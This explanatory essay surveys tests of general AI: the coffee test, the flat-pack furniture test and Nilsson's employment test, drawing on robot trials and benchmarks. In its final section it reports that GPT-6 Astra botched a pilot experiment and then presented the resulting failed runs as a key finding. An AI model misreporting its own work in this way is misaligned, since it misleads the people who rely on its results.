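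Within days, the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark reported that others in the field denied the model could generalise at all (极客公园, *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化*, 2026). The disagreement is partly about what has to be new for a trial to count as generalisation. Figure called its trials "zero-shot", which means doing something without any examples of it. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, explains that the term refers to the homes and the objects. The company made three separate policies from one base model, one for each chore, and each learned from recordings of its own chore. So Helix 2.5 generalises to new bedrooms, but nobody has shown that it could make coffee on request.

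智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), another Chinese report, describes the four hours of video that Figure released. In one scene the robot misses its grip on the last item on the floor, changes its angle and tries again. This is encouraging because a robot needs to recover from mistakes in a place where it hasn't practised. In the same scene a person hands it the basket, which would break the coffee test's rule against physical help. The robot takes more than five minutes to fold four towels.

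The number of homes matters more than the number of trials for predicting how a robot would perform in a new home. Each home hosted several trials, which shared conditions such as a cramped bedroom, so the 420 results provide much less evidence than results from 420 different homes would. Thirty homes is still a large sample for this field. At a success rate of 56 percent, a robot would complete five trials in a row only about 6 percent of the time. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, seems right to conclude that a substantial gap remains between such demonstrations and dependable housework.

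### Twenty homes and one chore

Sunday reported a much higher number in December 2026. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) describes how Sunday's robot Memo folded laundry in 20 homes that autumn with no extra training for any of them. Over several weeks, it handled 1,860 items of clothing in 121 folding sessions without a hardware failure. It worked without teleoperation for 99.8 percent of its time on the task.

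The 99.8 percent is a share of time, not a success rate, so it does not by itself show that Memo is far ahead of Helix 2.5. If each of the 121 sessions took an hour, people would have been in control for about 14 and a half of the 7,260 minutes. That could mean five interventions of nearly three minutes each, in which case at least 116 sessions went through without help. It could also mean 29 interventions of 30 seconds each, in which case as many as a quarter of the sessions needed a person. Both cases fit the company's statement that interventions lasted less than three minutes on average.

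Time without teleoperation also doesn't measure the quality of the work. A robot that folds a shirt badly, or leaves it in the basket, still adds to that time as long as nobody takes over. Under Figure's rule, by contrast, a trial doesn't count as a success if it includes even one safety intervention, however short. Comparing the two companies would require knowing how many of Memo's sessions ended with everything properly folded and no human help.

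Sunday did report a success rate for an earlier test, saying in July 2026 that Memo, running the new ACT-2 model, succeeded more than 99 percent of the time at folding clothes in unfamiliar homes, including clothes it had not specifically trained on. To train the robot, volunteers do household chores in gloves rather than controlling it by ordinary teleoperation. The gloves cost about $200 each and have nearly the same shape and sensors as the robot's hands. The robot then practises by itself on the company's test rigs. Folding laundry is hard because cloth never lies the same way twice, so 99 percent in new homes would be excellent.

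The 20-home trial tested Memo on only one chore, laundry, though Sunday has shown it doing other things, including making espresso. When Sunday announced the December results on X, one commenter asked whether the robot could do anything besides fold, such as iron or make a bed. The households also came from the company's own waiting list, so they wanted the robot in their homes.

### How small errors add up

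Household tasks are hard to do reliably partly because they have many steps. If a robot succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time, and any failure ruins the task, its chance of completing a ten-step task is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. To complete the whole task 90 percent of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99 percent of the time.

To clear a living room, Figure's robot has to put away around 14 toys without missing one. A success rate of 40 percent sounds poor, but it implies about 94 percent per toy if we treat the toys as independent of each other. Measures such as task progress or instructions followed can therefore look excellent while many whole tasks fail, which is one reason to be careful with them.

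The calculation is too pessimistic for a robot that notices its mistakes and tries again, as Helix 2.5 did with the item it missed. If the robot gets a second try at every step, with the same 95 percent chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75 percent of the time and all ten succeed about 98 percent of the time. But a robot can't take back coffee it has poured onto the counter, and if it failed because it misunderstood the machine, it will probably fail again in the same way.

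### Where the coffee test stands

None of these robots has passed the coffee test, in either its full or its short version. π0.7 made espresso, but it had trained on that task, and it used an unfamiliar appliance properly only with a coach or after training on the coach's instructions. Its trials in unseen kitchens involved other chores. Helix 2.5 and Memo worked in far more unseen homes, but only on chores they had trained on, none of which required figuring out how to use an unfamiliar machine.

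The short test is now the more realistic target. A robot that combined Helix 2.5's ability to work in strange homes with π0.7's skill at handling kitchen equipment would have most of what it needs to pass. It would still have to work out how to use the machine from a single request, and π0.7 stalled when it had to do this with an air fryer. To find out whether a robot can pass, a team would have to put it in an unseen home with a coffee machine it had never encountered, ask for coffee once, and not intervene. The full test is further off, because these trials barely covered some of its steps.

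| Step in the full coffee test | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ring or knock at the front door | π0.7 opens a self-closing closet door and drives through it, as Ai and colleagues report | A doorbell, and an entrance it doesn't know |
| Explain itself and enter when invited | None in these trials | The whole exchange with a householder |
| Find the kitchen without bumping into anything | Helix 2.5 moves around furnished rooms in 30 unseen homes | A search for the right room, with people and pets about |
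| Locate the coffee and the equipment | π0.7 retrieves an object hidden in a drawer, and the Edinburgh arm opens a drawer to look for a mug | A search through a whole unfamiliar kitchen |
| Make coffee with whatever is there | π0.7 makes espresso reliably after training on the task, and loads an unfamiliar air fryer with spoken coaching | An unfamiliar coffee machine, used without coaching |
| Make it to the householder's taste | π0.7 counts out exactly two scoops of beans | Asking the householder and turning the answer into an amount |
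| Serve it in another room | Helix 2.5 sets a basket of toys down in a corner of the living room, as 智东西 describes | A full cup and a second room |

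## The flat-pack furniture test

In the flat-pack furniture test, a robot has to assemble a table or a chair from parts by following the diagrams in a manual, whereas in the coffee test it has to work out an unfamiliar machine without one.

### Who proposed it

Gary Marcus (2017), in *Am I Human?*, an article for Scientific American, credits the test to Charles Ortiz, who directed an AI laboratory at the speech-recognition company Nuance. Marcus calls Ortiz's proposal a Construction Challenge. *Beyond the Turing Test* (Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, 2016) summarises Ortiz's argument that AI needs tests that cover language, perception, reasoning and action together, and that building something from a bag of parts would do that. People often credit the test to Marcus himself. In January 2015, when he was a psychologist at New York University, he helped to run a workshop in Austin, Texas, where about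 50 researchers discussed replacements for Turing's test. Vice's *The Plan to Replace the Turing Test with a Turing Olympics* reported that he called one of the ideas the "Ikea test".

The journalist John Pavlus set out the terms in a sidebar to Marcus's article. In the construction track, a robot builds a structure from a pile of parts using verbal, written and illustrated instructions, a task Pavlus compares to assembling IKEA furniture. In the exploration track, the robot gets toy blocks and increasingly creative requests, such as building a house and then attaching a garage to it. Each track ends with the robot explaining what it did. Most people remember the test only as a robot assembling flat-pack furniture, which leaves out the toy blocks and the explanation.

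The organisers hadn't yet written any rules. Marcus told Vice that the contest would probably start in simulation, though the ultimate winner would need a real robot and real objects. He left open whether a machine should have to match a child, an average adult or an expert.

### What it demands

The robot has to work out from each diagram what has changed since the last one. It has to find the right part in the pile, even when two panels differ only in where the holes are. Then it has to grip, turn and join the parts, some of which may be too big for one hand. If it puts a panel on backwards, it has to notice and undo the mistake. Some versions add a helper, including one Nautilus describes in which the robot reads the instructions, chooses a piece and holds it in position while a human teammate turns the screw. That version should produce fewer false failures, because a robot with clumsy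 hands could still show that it understood the job.

Ortiz thought the test "essentially impossible to game". The only way to cheat he could imagine was for somebody to post instructions online for building everything ever built. He was worried about machines looking up the answers, which was a problem for some of the written tests the workshop discussed. But in the construction track the robot gets the instructions anyway. An easier way to cheat is to find out which piece of furniture the test will use and prepare the robot for that one. The published terms don't prevent this, since they don't say who chooses the furniture or when the team learns what it is.

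Pavlus rated the difficulty "science-fictional". By then, robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had been assembling IKEA furniture for about four years.

### IkeaBot and the Nanyang chair

The MIT system, IkeaBot, dates from 2013. *AssemblyLens* (2026) recounts that it coordinated several robots and that its software worked out the assembly plan from a geometric description of the parts. According to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by the blog climateerinvest (2018), it needed no human input, "not even instructions". This is impressive as planning, but IkeaBot didn't have to read a manual. Someone had to supply the exact shape of every part, which a person opening the box doesn't have.

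Five years later, engineers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore bought a STEFAN chair kit from a local IKEA store. In *Can robots assemble an IKEA chair?*, Suárez-Ruiz, Zhou and Pham describe how two ordinary industrial arms put the frame together. The system took 3 seconds to locate the randomly scattered parts by matching stored models of them to data from a 3D camera. Software then spent 11 minutes 21 seconds planning collision-free movements, and the arms spent 8 minutes 55 seconds carrying them out, for a total of 20 minutes 19 seconds.

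The hardest part was fitting the wooden pins, which required an accuracy better than 2 millimetres. The arm pressed each pin against the wood with a steady force of 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.5-litre bottle of water, and slid it along a spiral. When the resistance vanished, the pin was over the hole, and the arm pushed it in. All 28 insertions worked. The team filmed one full run in a single take but gave no success rate for the whole job. The robot also left the chair without its seat and stabilising screws, as Scientific American noted.

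The Economist's *IKEA furniture and the limits of AI* ran under the heading "The Kamprad test", after IKEA's founder, and joked that humanity's time as master of the planet was over. The engineers, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, wrote that the robot planned and controlled each step automatically, but they had "hard-coded" the order of the steps "through a considerable engineering effort". They hoped that a later system would get the order from the manual.

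The Nanyang robot passes the one-line version of the test without showing general intelligence. It handled the parts very well, and its spiral search corrected small errors of position. But it read no diagrams, and it recognised the parts only because it already had models of them. To build a different chair, the engineers would have had to write another sequence, which is what makes a system narrow. A strict judge could fail the robot for the missing seat, but that would be the wrong reason, because adding routines for the seat and screws would have let it build a complete chair without making it more general.

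The robot would have failed Ortiz's test as he defined it, because it followed no instructions and couldn't explain what it had done. It passes only if the test is reduced to its physical result.

### Robots that learn to assemble

In 2023, robots that learned from demonstrations were still far behind hand-coded ones. *FurnitureBench* (2023) used a single robot arm to test learned methods on 3D-printed models of furniture, and the methods completed at most 2 of the 12 subtasks on average.

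In *FurnitureVLA*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much further, using two arms and full-size furniture. They fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on three IKEA products: the LACK side table, the KALLAX shelf and the IVAR chair. They divided each assembly into four to seven subtasks, each with its own written instruction. Along with movements, the model predicts its progress on the current subtask, from 0 to 1. Once the prediction stays above 0.95, the system moves on to the next instruction.

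In simulation, the learned system completed the whole task 98 percent of the time for the table, 85 percent for the shelf and 56 percent for the chair. A scripted planner that knew the exact position of every part managed 99, 62 and 37 percent. Learning now matches scripting on the table, the easiest of the three, and beats it on the shelf and chair, even though the planner had better information.

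Success was lower on real robots. In 15 trials for each product, the robot assembled the table 11 times (73 percent) and the chair 6 times (40 percent). Adding simulated demonstrations to the training data raised the table's score to 14 out of 15, but with so few trials the improvement could easily be luck. When the researchers tested the table's four subtasks separately, the robot completed each at least 93 percent of the time. At 93 percent each, all four in a row would succeed about 75 percent of the time, which is close to the original 73 percent.

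The robot had a lot of help, however. Ma and colleagues replaced the screws and other fasteners with magnets, which snap together when the parts are within about a centimetre of each other. Each part started within 3 centimetres of its usual place, and an operator had already teleoperated the arms through 50 assemblies of the table and 100 of the chair. The magnets partly explain why an assembly takes only about one to two and a half minutes, while the Nanyang arms took 20. They also compensate for imprecise placement. In simulation, average success fell from 80 to 18 percent when the researchers cut the permitted error to a quarter, or 2.5 millimetres for small parts and 5 for large ones, which is still more than the Nanyang robot was allowed.

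Without the extra training, π0.5 failed all 300 simulated assemblies, so its skill at housework did not extend to furniture assembly. The demonstrations prepared FurnitureVLA for particular products, roughly as the hard-coded sequence prepared the Nanyang robot, and in both cases people supplied the order of the steps.

### Reading the manual

*Manual2Skill++* (Tie, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses the part that these robots skipped by having a vision-language model read the manuals. For each step, the model first counts the connectors of each type, then identifies which holes they join. In the first step of assembling one chair, it infers from the drawing that the step needs two wooden dowels, then picks a pair of holes for each from 16 numbered points on two parts.

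Software then calculates how to place one part against the other. It looks for the rotation R and shift t that make the following sum, taken over all the connectors between the two parts, as small as possible:

|Rx + t − y|² + α|Rm + n|²

Here x and y are the positions of the two holes that a connector joins, and m and n are the directions the holes face. The first term is zero when the holes meet, the second is zero when they face each other, and α sets the weight of the second. This requires the exact position of every hole, so Tie and colleagues assume precise 3D models of all the parts. They ran the assemblies only in simulation, where two parts joined by a dowel lock together once they are close enough.

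AI models used to read furniture manuals badly. *Retrieval-Augmented Robots via Retrieve-Reason-Act* (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the complete manuals for 102 IKEA products, and it still missed nearly half of the connections between parts. It could guess a fair number of the connections without a manual, because it knew things such as that chair legs usually attach to seats. A robot could therefore complete some of a furniture test using general knowledge. *CAPER* (Xi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models may understand an action but confuse the parts. In its tests, the plans called for 51 more pieces than the kits contained, until the researchers added a step that checks each plan against the parts list.

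Newer models are much better at some of this. In September 2026 Epoch AI released a benchmark of 60 photographs of IKEA furniture deliberately assembled wrongly. The AI has to compare each photograph with the manual and find the mistake. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 80 percent of the time, while the best model of November 2025 managed 28 percent. The model is slow, with a median time of about 3 minutes, according to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*.

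Epoch AI's researchers had first tried something closer to the real test. They acted as the AI's robot, asking it what to do and following its instructions almost to the letter. Ethnos' *AI vs IKEA* (2026) reports that one of them, Greg Burnham, said the results were often chaotic. This is only an anecdote, but it is useful because humans did the physical work, so the chaos must have come largely from the instructions or from information lost when one party sees and another acts.

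Finding a mistake in a photograph is also easier than supervising an assembly as it happens. When Ma and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra look at images once a second and judge whether the robot had finished each subtask, average success in simulation fell from 80 percent to 6 percent.

*JARVIS* (2026) tests reading and building together. An AI model gets a manual with only pictures and must add bricks to a half-built Lego model by writing code for a simulated robot arm. The researchers supply a library of general movements, such as grasping and placing, but nothing specific to the Lego model. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for bricks that end up near the right place. The best of nine AI models scored 17.39. Even when the half-built Lego model was simple, average scores fell from 40 with one or two bricks missing to 18 with three to five missing.

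The models were also poor at repairing mistakes. In 25 tasks where something had gone wrong, the chance to recover raised the average score only from 54.73 to 55.14. The nine models did not include GPT-6 Astra. Scores on Epoch AI's photographs have risen fast, so a newer model might do considerably better.

### Closing the loophole

Three extra conditions would exclude the Nanyang chair. First, the product should be unseen, with no code written or recordings collected for it by the team. Since manufacturers publish their manuals, the safest choice would be a piece designed for the test. Second, the robot should get only the printed instructions, without 3D models of the parts. Third, the team should not program the robot for the task or give it demonstrations, because otherwise it could pass after 100 practice runs on the same chair.

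| System | Where the plan came from | What else people supplied | What it built |
|---|---|---|---|
| IkeaBot | Its own reasoning about the parts | Exact shapes of the parts | Real furniture |
| Nanyang chair | The engineers | 3D models of the parts | A real chair frame |
| Manual2Skill++ | The printed manual | 3D models of the parts | Simulated furniture and toys |
| FurnitureVLA | Written instructions for each subtask | 50 to 100 demonstrations per product, and magnets | A real table and chair |
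| Best model in *JARVIS* | A manual made of pictures | A library of general movements | Small parts of simulated Lego models, mostly badly |

None of these systems has met all three conditions with real furniture. The Lego models come closest to working under those conditions, but they mostly fail. *The Robots Build Now, Too*, from the company Generalist, describes a robot that copies a small Lego structure built by a person instead of reading a manual. The robot needs no engineering specific to that structure. But a finished example is much easier to interpret than a manual, and Lego bricks need no screws.

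The rules would also have to require ordinary shop-bought furniture. The Robot Report describes an MIT arm that responds to a spoken request by building a stool from modular components in as little as five minutes. Allowing such components would defeat the purpose of the test, as allowing a robot with a built-in coffeemaker would in the coffee test.

The three conditions together would still not exclude a robot that had trained on a thousand other flat-pack products and could do nothing else. Ortiz's exploration track would be more likely to exclude it, because there is no manual for attaching a garage to a house made of toy blocks.

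## The employment test: Nilsson's proposal and how to count jobs

Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs that people do for pay. These jobs are many and varied, so a specialist, such as a robot that can only build furniture, would do poorly.

### What Nilsson proposed

In his 2005 article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", Nilsson measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do "acceptably". That is a fairly low standard for any single job, since many people keep their jobs by doing work that is only acceptable.

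Nilsson illustrated the idea with 22 jobs from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 according to his 2008 lecture. The table below sorts the 22 jobs by how much of the work needs a body. Desk jobs are those a person could do almost entirely by computer and telephone.

| Kind of work | Jobs in Nilsson's sample |
|---|---|
| Desk (7) | Financial examiner; computer programmer; paralegal; proofreader; geographer; procurement and sales engineer; marriage and family counselor |
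| Mixed (7) | Meeting and convention planner; receptionist; library assistant; lodging manager; tour guide and escort; security guard; retail salesperson |
| Physical (8) | Maid and housekeeping cleaner; roofer's helper; farm, greenhouse and nursery worker; dishwasher; home health aide; small engine repairer; engine and other machine assembler; hand packer and packager |

Some of the placements are debatable. A geographer may do fieldwork, and some receptionists never meet a visitor.

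Nilsson's reply to colleagues who might find the test too hard is that humans do all of these jobs. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to be building human-level AI and wants an easier test, but it doesn't show that a machine that passes must be generally intelligent.

Nilsson's main claim, quoted by Adams and colleagues, was that human-level AI would "necessarily imply" that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. So if machines can't do most paid work, human-level AI hasn't arrived. But if they can, that doesn't prove it has, because there may be other ways to get the work done. Nilsson (2010) restated the test in a history of the field, again writing that human-level AI implies "(at least)" knowing how to build machines that do what we now pay people to do.

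### The capability to automate a job

People who cite the employment test often leave out two of its clauses. The first is that a job counts once machines are capable of doing it, whether or not they actually do it. MIRI records that Nilsson modified his original, simpler wording partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, "just as manufacturing buggy whips did". Few people make whips for horse-drawn carriages now because cars replaced the carriages, so the loss of those jobs shouldn't count as progress in AI.

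People may also keep doing a job that a machine could do, because the law requires a licensed person, customers prefer a human, or the machine costs more. Hall, writing for the Foresight Institute, added another reason, Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Even if machines were better than people at everything, it could still pay to leave people the work where their disadvantage is smallest.

Employment figures are therefore a poor guide to the score. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* gives the example of cash machines. They made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers rose, while tellers spent less time counting notes. The same article cites studies in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 16 percent in the professions most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed, and other research in which exposed industries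 added jobs faster than the rest. Neither finding shows how many of those jobs a machine could do.

The clause makes the test fairer but harder to run. It's easy to look up how many people work as proofreaders, but finding out whether a machine could replace them means giving it a proofreader's work and checking the results. The clause also sets no limit on cost, so a machine that did a dishwasher's job for $500 an hour would arguably count.

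### One learner or thousands of specialists

The second clause concerns how the machines come to do the jobs. Nilsson wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" rather than a special-purpose system built for each job on the list. He had been saying something similar since 1995, when he called for "habile" systems, which would learn to use specialised software tools the way people do.

The fraction alone does not enforce this. A company that built 22 machines, one for each job in the sample, would score 22 out of 22 even though none of the machines could do a second job. Such a collection is an example of what Muehlhauser calls "Kludge AI".

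Hall's argument that cost would rule out narrow systems for the coffee test is much weaker for jobs. A machine that does one well-paid job pays for itself whether or not it can do another, so businesses have a reason to buy specialized machines one at a time. Ordinary commerce could produce the collection of narrow systems that Nilsson was trying to avoid, and each one would raise the score.

Insisting on a single machine doesn't help much, because a computer with 22 unrelated programs on its disk is still one computer. In the lecture, Nilsson quotes Turing's point that one universal computer can replace endless different machines once somebody has programmed it for each job. A general system differs from a narrow one in how it acquires the twenty-third job. The no-reprogramming requirement of Adams and colleagues addresses this difference, but the fraction of jobs a machine can do doesn't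 measure it.

In 1996 Nilsson challenged researchers to build a robot to run errands in an ordinary office building, and he repeats the terms in his book. The robot has to do, or learn to do, any task that the occupants might reasonably expect of something with its sensors and limbs. They may instruct and train it, but nobody may write new code for it after it leaves the factory, and it has to stay on the job for a year without going back there. Nilsson didn't think its builders could anticipate everything people would ask for.

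The employment test could borrow these rules. The testers would draw jobs at random from the full list only after the developers had handed over a finished system. The system would get the same training as a new employee, and its score would be the share of those jobs it learned to do acceptably. A collection of specialists could still do well if it already covered most of the list, so the testers would want to include some new or obscure jobs. They might also judge each system only on jobs its body allows, as Nilsson did with the office robot. An AI model without arms would then not fail unfairly, but its score would support a much narrower claim about what it can do.

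### An exam for every job

MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser, who leaned towards the employment test as his working definition of AGI, suggested running it with a standard list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each. His example was the American commercial driver's licence, which has both a written exam and a driving exam.

Exams are attractive because they have a pass mark and can be repeated. For licensed trades, they are also written by people with no stake in how the machine does. But nobody has to pass an exam to wash dishes or pack boxes, so the testers would have to invent many of the exams.

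Exams also work differently on machines. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that these tests were designed to distinguish between people, so their designers took for granted that every candidate has the basic features of human intelligence. An exam for paralegals can stick to legal knowledge because the examiners assume that a candidate who has it can also keep track of a case over several months, or notice that a client is upset. With a machine, that assumption may be false. The driving test in Muehlhauser's example avoids most of this problem because the candidate has to drive. Exams of that kind are more like a short trial period in the job, and their cost is closer to that of a trial.

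The OECD has instead asked experts to judge what AI can do. For *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, experts rated AI on 13 tasks from various occupations, which called for reasoning, language, or sensing and movement, partly to find out what made such ratings difficult. In a second round, in September 2022, the organisers listed the capabilities each task required and had the experts rate those, hoping this would help the experts look past the details of a particular workplace. Asking experts takes far less work than testing a machine in every occupation. However, their ratings are still opinions about what a machine could do, and experts have a poor record of judging this for chess and housework.

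### One person or all of humanity

Muehlhauser admitted that his version was a bit "unfair", since probably no single person could pass all the exams. This exposes an ambiguity in Nilsson's reply to his colleagues, because humans do all of those things collectively but not individually. A financial examiner asked to repair small engines and counsel couples would probably fail at both. If the test requires a machine to match what humanity can do collectively, it has the odd result that no person has ever had human-level intelligence.

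Muehlhauser argued in defence that many unusually able people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each. A general machine, with its near-perfect memory, faster thinking and no need for sleep, should complete the training much sooner. On this view, the long list tests the ability to learn, and the machine has to do more than a person only because it has more time.

That seems reasonable, but Nilsson's wording suggests a simpler answer. He wanted a system that could learn *any* of the thousands of jobs, which doesn't require it to have learned them all. A capable young adult nearly fits that description. She could learn a good share of the jobs on the list, but she will probably learn only a few, and nobody knows which. Drawing jobs at random and then training the machine in them would hold it to roughly this standard, whereas examining it in all 1,500 at once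 would demand skills that only a whole society has.

Some researchers think human performance is the wrong standard. Hayes and Ford objected that computers already outdo people at many things, so matching us is in some ways too modest a goal, and that there is no shortage of humans. Nilsson answered that employers will always want something cheaper than a person, however many people there are. Brynjolfsson (2022) goes further in *The Turing Trap*, arguing that artificial *general* intelligence, taken literally, would be able to solve any problem that any existing person, animal or machine can solve. No list of human jobs could test for such a wide range of abilities.

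### Counting the 22 jobs

Even if everyone agrees which jobs a machine can do, its score depends on how they count the jobs. Nilsson's phrase, "the fraction of these jobs", suggests that each job counts once. A machine that could do only the seven desk jobs in his sample would score 7 out of 22, or 32 percent, and one that could also do the mixed jobs would score 64 percent. If we moved receptionists and meeting planners to the desk column, the first machine's score would rise to 41 percent, even though the machine had not changed.

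Jobs also differ enormously in how many people hold them. Among six jobs from the sample, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists 4.3 million home health and personal care aides, whom the bureau counts together, and 3.9 million retail salespersons in May 2025. It lists only 142,860 meeting and event planners, 92,230 computer programmers, 67,830 financial examiners and 42,620 lodging managers.

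Average pay runs in roughly the opposite order. Programmers and financial examiners earned a little over $105,000 a year on average, lodging managers $78,740 and event planners $66,520. Aides and retail salespersons are among eight low-paid jobs in the bureau's ten largest, and average pay for those eight ranges from $32,150 to $46,590. Multiplying each job's number of workers by its average pay gives its share of the wages, but only as a range, because the pay for aides and retail salespersons is itself given as a range.

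| What the machine can do | Each job counts once | By number of workers | By wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two desk jobs (programmer, financial examiner) | 33% | 2% | 4–6% |
| The two desk jobs and the three mixed jobs | 83% | 50% | 44–60% |
| The home health aide's job only | 17% | 50% | 40–56% |

A machine that could do only the aide's job would score half as much as the desk machine on the first count and about 27 times as much on the second. Another reason the wage figures are approximate is that the bureau calculates annual pay as if everyone worked 2,080 hours a year, which overstates pay in jobs with many part-timers.

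The result also depends on what we call a job. The bureau lists 1,687,890 software developers, with average pay of $148,100, separately from its 92,230 programmers. Nilsson probably had both in mind when he wrote "computer programmer". If we include the developers, the desk machine's score rises from 2 percent to 18 percent by number of workers, and from around 5 percent to between 40 and 49 percent by wages. Counting each job once has the same weakness, because whoever draws up the list decides whether programming is one entry or five. America's Job Bank had more than 1,500 entries, while the bureau's list has about 830.

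The differences are smaller across the whole economy, but still large. The three big groups that work mostly in offices are management, business and finance, and computing. Together they make up 17 percent of the workers in the bureau's figures and earn 30 percent of the wages. The figures exclude the self-employed, private households and most farms, so they omit many of the farm workers and some of the cleaners on Nilsson's list.

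Weighting jobs by workers or wages raises a further problem because the weights change as machines improve. If a machine took over proofreading completely, there would soon be no paid proofreaders, and the job would have no weight. The testers would have to fix the list and the weights at some date, but the list would then become outdated. Brynjolfsson cites research showing that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. He also imagines engineers in ancient Greece automating every job of their day, from herding sheep to weaving tunics. Their machines would score 100 percent on a list from 1500 BC but might be unable to do modern office work.

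How to count jobs should depend on what the test is for. Someone who wants to know how AI will affect the economy should weight jobs by their number of workers or their wages. Those weights are mostly a distraction when judging whether a machine is general, because selling shoes isn't a broader skill just because there are 4 million retail salespersons. It would be better to count each job once and choose jobs that differ from one another as much as possible, as Nilsson's 22 do.

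### When a machine can do most of a job

So far each job has been either within a machine's ability or beyond it, but most are bundles of tasks. Nilsson himself moved between the two, writing of "jobs" when he defined the test and of "most of the tasks" when he described what human-level AI would imply. The difference can be written down simply. Let w be the weight of each job, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let a be the share of its tasks that a machine can do. Then there are two possible scores:

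strict score = the sum of w over the jobs where a = 1

partial score = the sum of w × a over all the jobs

A machine that can do 90 percent of the tasks in each of the 22 jobs has a strict score of 0 and a partial score of 90 percent. A second machine that can do 11 of the jobs completely and nothing in the others scores 50 percent on both, so it ranks above the first machine on the strict score and below it on the partial score.

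This has happened with real estimates. Brynjolfsson describes a 2018 study in which he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations. They found that machine learning could do at least some of the tasks in most occupations but all of the tasks in none, so the strict score is zero. The finding was about the technology of 2018, but the gap between the two ways of counting doesn't depend on the date. His example is the radiologist, whose job has 27 tasks in the official American database of occupations, including reading mammograms and comforting a worried patient. AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist does, but if every task counts equally, that is 1/27, or about 4 percent, of the job. If tasks count by the hours they take, it could be much more.

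Counting jobs in finer units can lower the estimate of how many are at risk of automation. Sendfull's *Principle #2* compares two well-known forecasts. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne treated each of 702 occupations as a single unit and estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk. Three years later, an OECD study that broke jobs into tasks put the figure at 9 percent, because even occupations labelled high-risk included work that was hard to automate.

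A score of 0.9 also doesn't show which tenth of the job is left. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, distinguish between automating the expert tasks in an occupation and automating the inexpert ones. If a machine gathers the records for a financial examiner, the remaining work is judgement that takes years to learn, and fewer people may be able to do the job. If the machine supplies the judgement instead, almost anyone might be able to do the rest, though the partial score could be the same.

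Even at 0.9, an employer may need more than a tenth of its staff. Ten proofreaders could perhaps pass their leftover tasks to one colleague. But if the tenth of a home health aide's job that a machine can't do is helping someone out of the bath, a person still has to be in each house.

The strict score is closer to what Nilsson asked for, since he wanted to know which jobs machines could acceptably perform. It is also the better sign of generality, because the last tasks to be automated tend to be odd, infrequent ones that nobody prepared the machine for, and handling those is most of what separates a general system from a narrow one. The partial score is more useful for tracking progress, because the strict score may stay near zero for years and then rise quickly.

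### Later versions of the test

Popular versions of the test have tended to get shorter. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* describes it in terms of a single economically important job. This version omits Nilsson's fraction of jobs, so it no longer tests breadth, and a narrow system can pass by mastering one such job.

The best-known descendant of Nilsson's test is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This keeps Nilsson's economic criterion but changes nearly all the other terms. The machine has to outperform people, whereas Nilsson asked only for acceptable work. But it has to do so only at "most" work, which is easier than doing every job on a list and gives the test a rough pass mark. "Highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs a person to check every step.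 Nilsson may have taken that independence for granted when he wrote of performing a job.

"Economically valuable work" doesn't specify whether to count jobs or tasks, though the word "valuable" seems to suggest weighting by money. If we weight by wages and take "most" to mean more than half, a machine that did everything in the three office groups would fall short, at 30 percent. It would also have to do much of the work in schools, hospitals, shops or factories.

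The charter's definition also does not require an educable learner. It uses the plural "systems" and sets no condition on how they acquire their skills, so a large enough collection of specialized systems could meet it.

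## AI systems on samples of paid work

Nobody has measured Nilsson's fraction, because that would mean trying a machine in every job. Several groups have instead given AI models samples of paid desk work and compared the results with what professionals produce. At the end of 2025, one model matched professionals about three-quarters of the time on one sample and almost never on another.

### Trying to replace the staff of Epoch AI

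In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on work that its own staff do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks.

Epoch had published a similar test of slightly older models in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe it in *The Epoch Brief*. The test had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch then scored the work against a rubric listing what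 it would expect from an employee.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the rubric items on average. Their strict score was zero, and Hong and colleagues count the work as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back every time if a person had submitted it.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra produced a result that satisfied much of the rubric but was still useless. It had to run a pilot experiment, a small trial before a larger study, on the abilities of other AI models. It limited how much text those models could produce in one run (their token budget), but set the limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have raised the limit and repeated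 the failed runs before drawing any conclusion.

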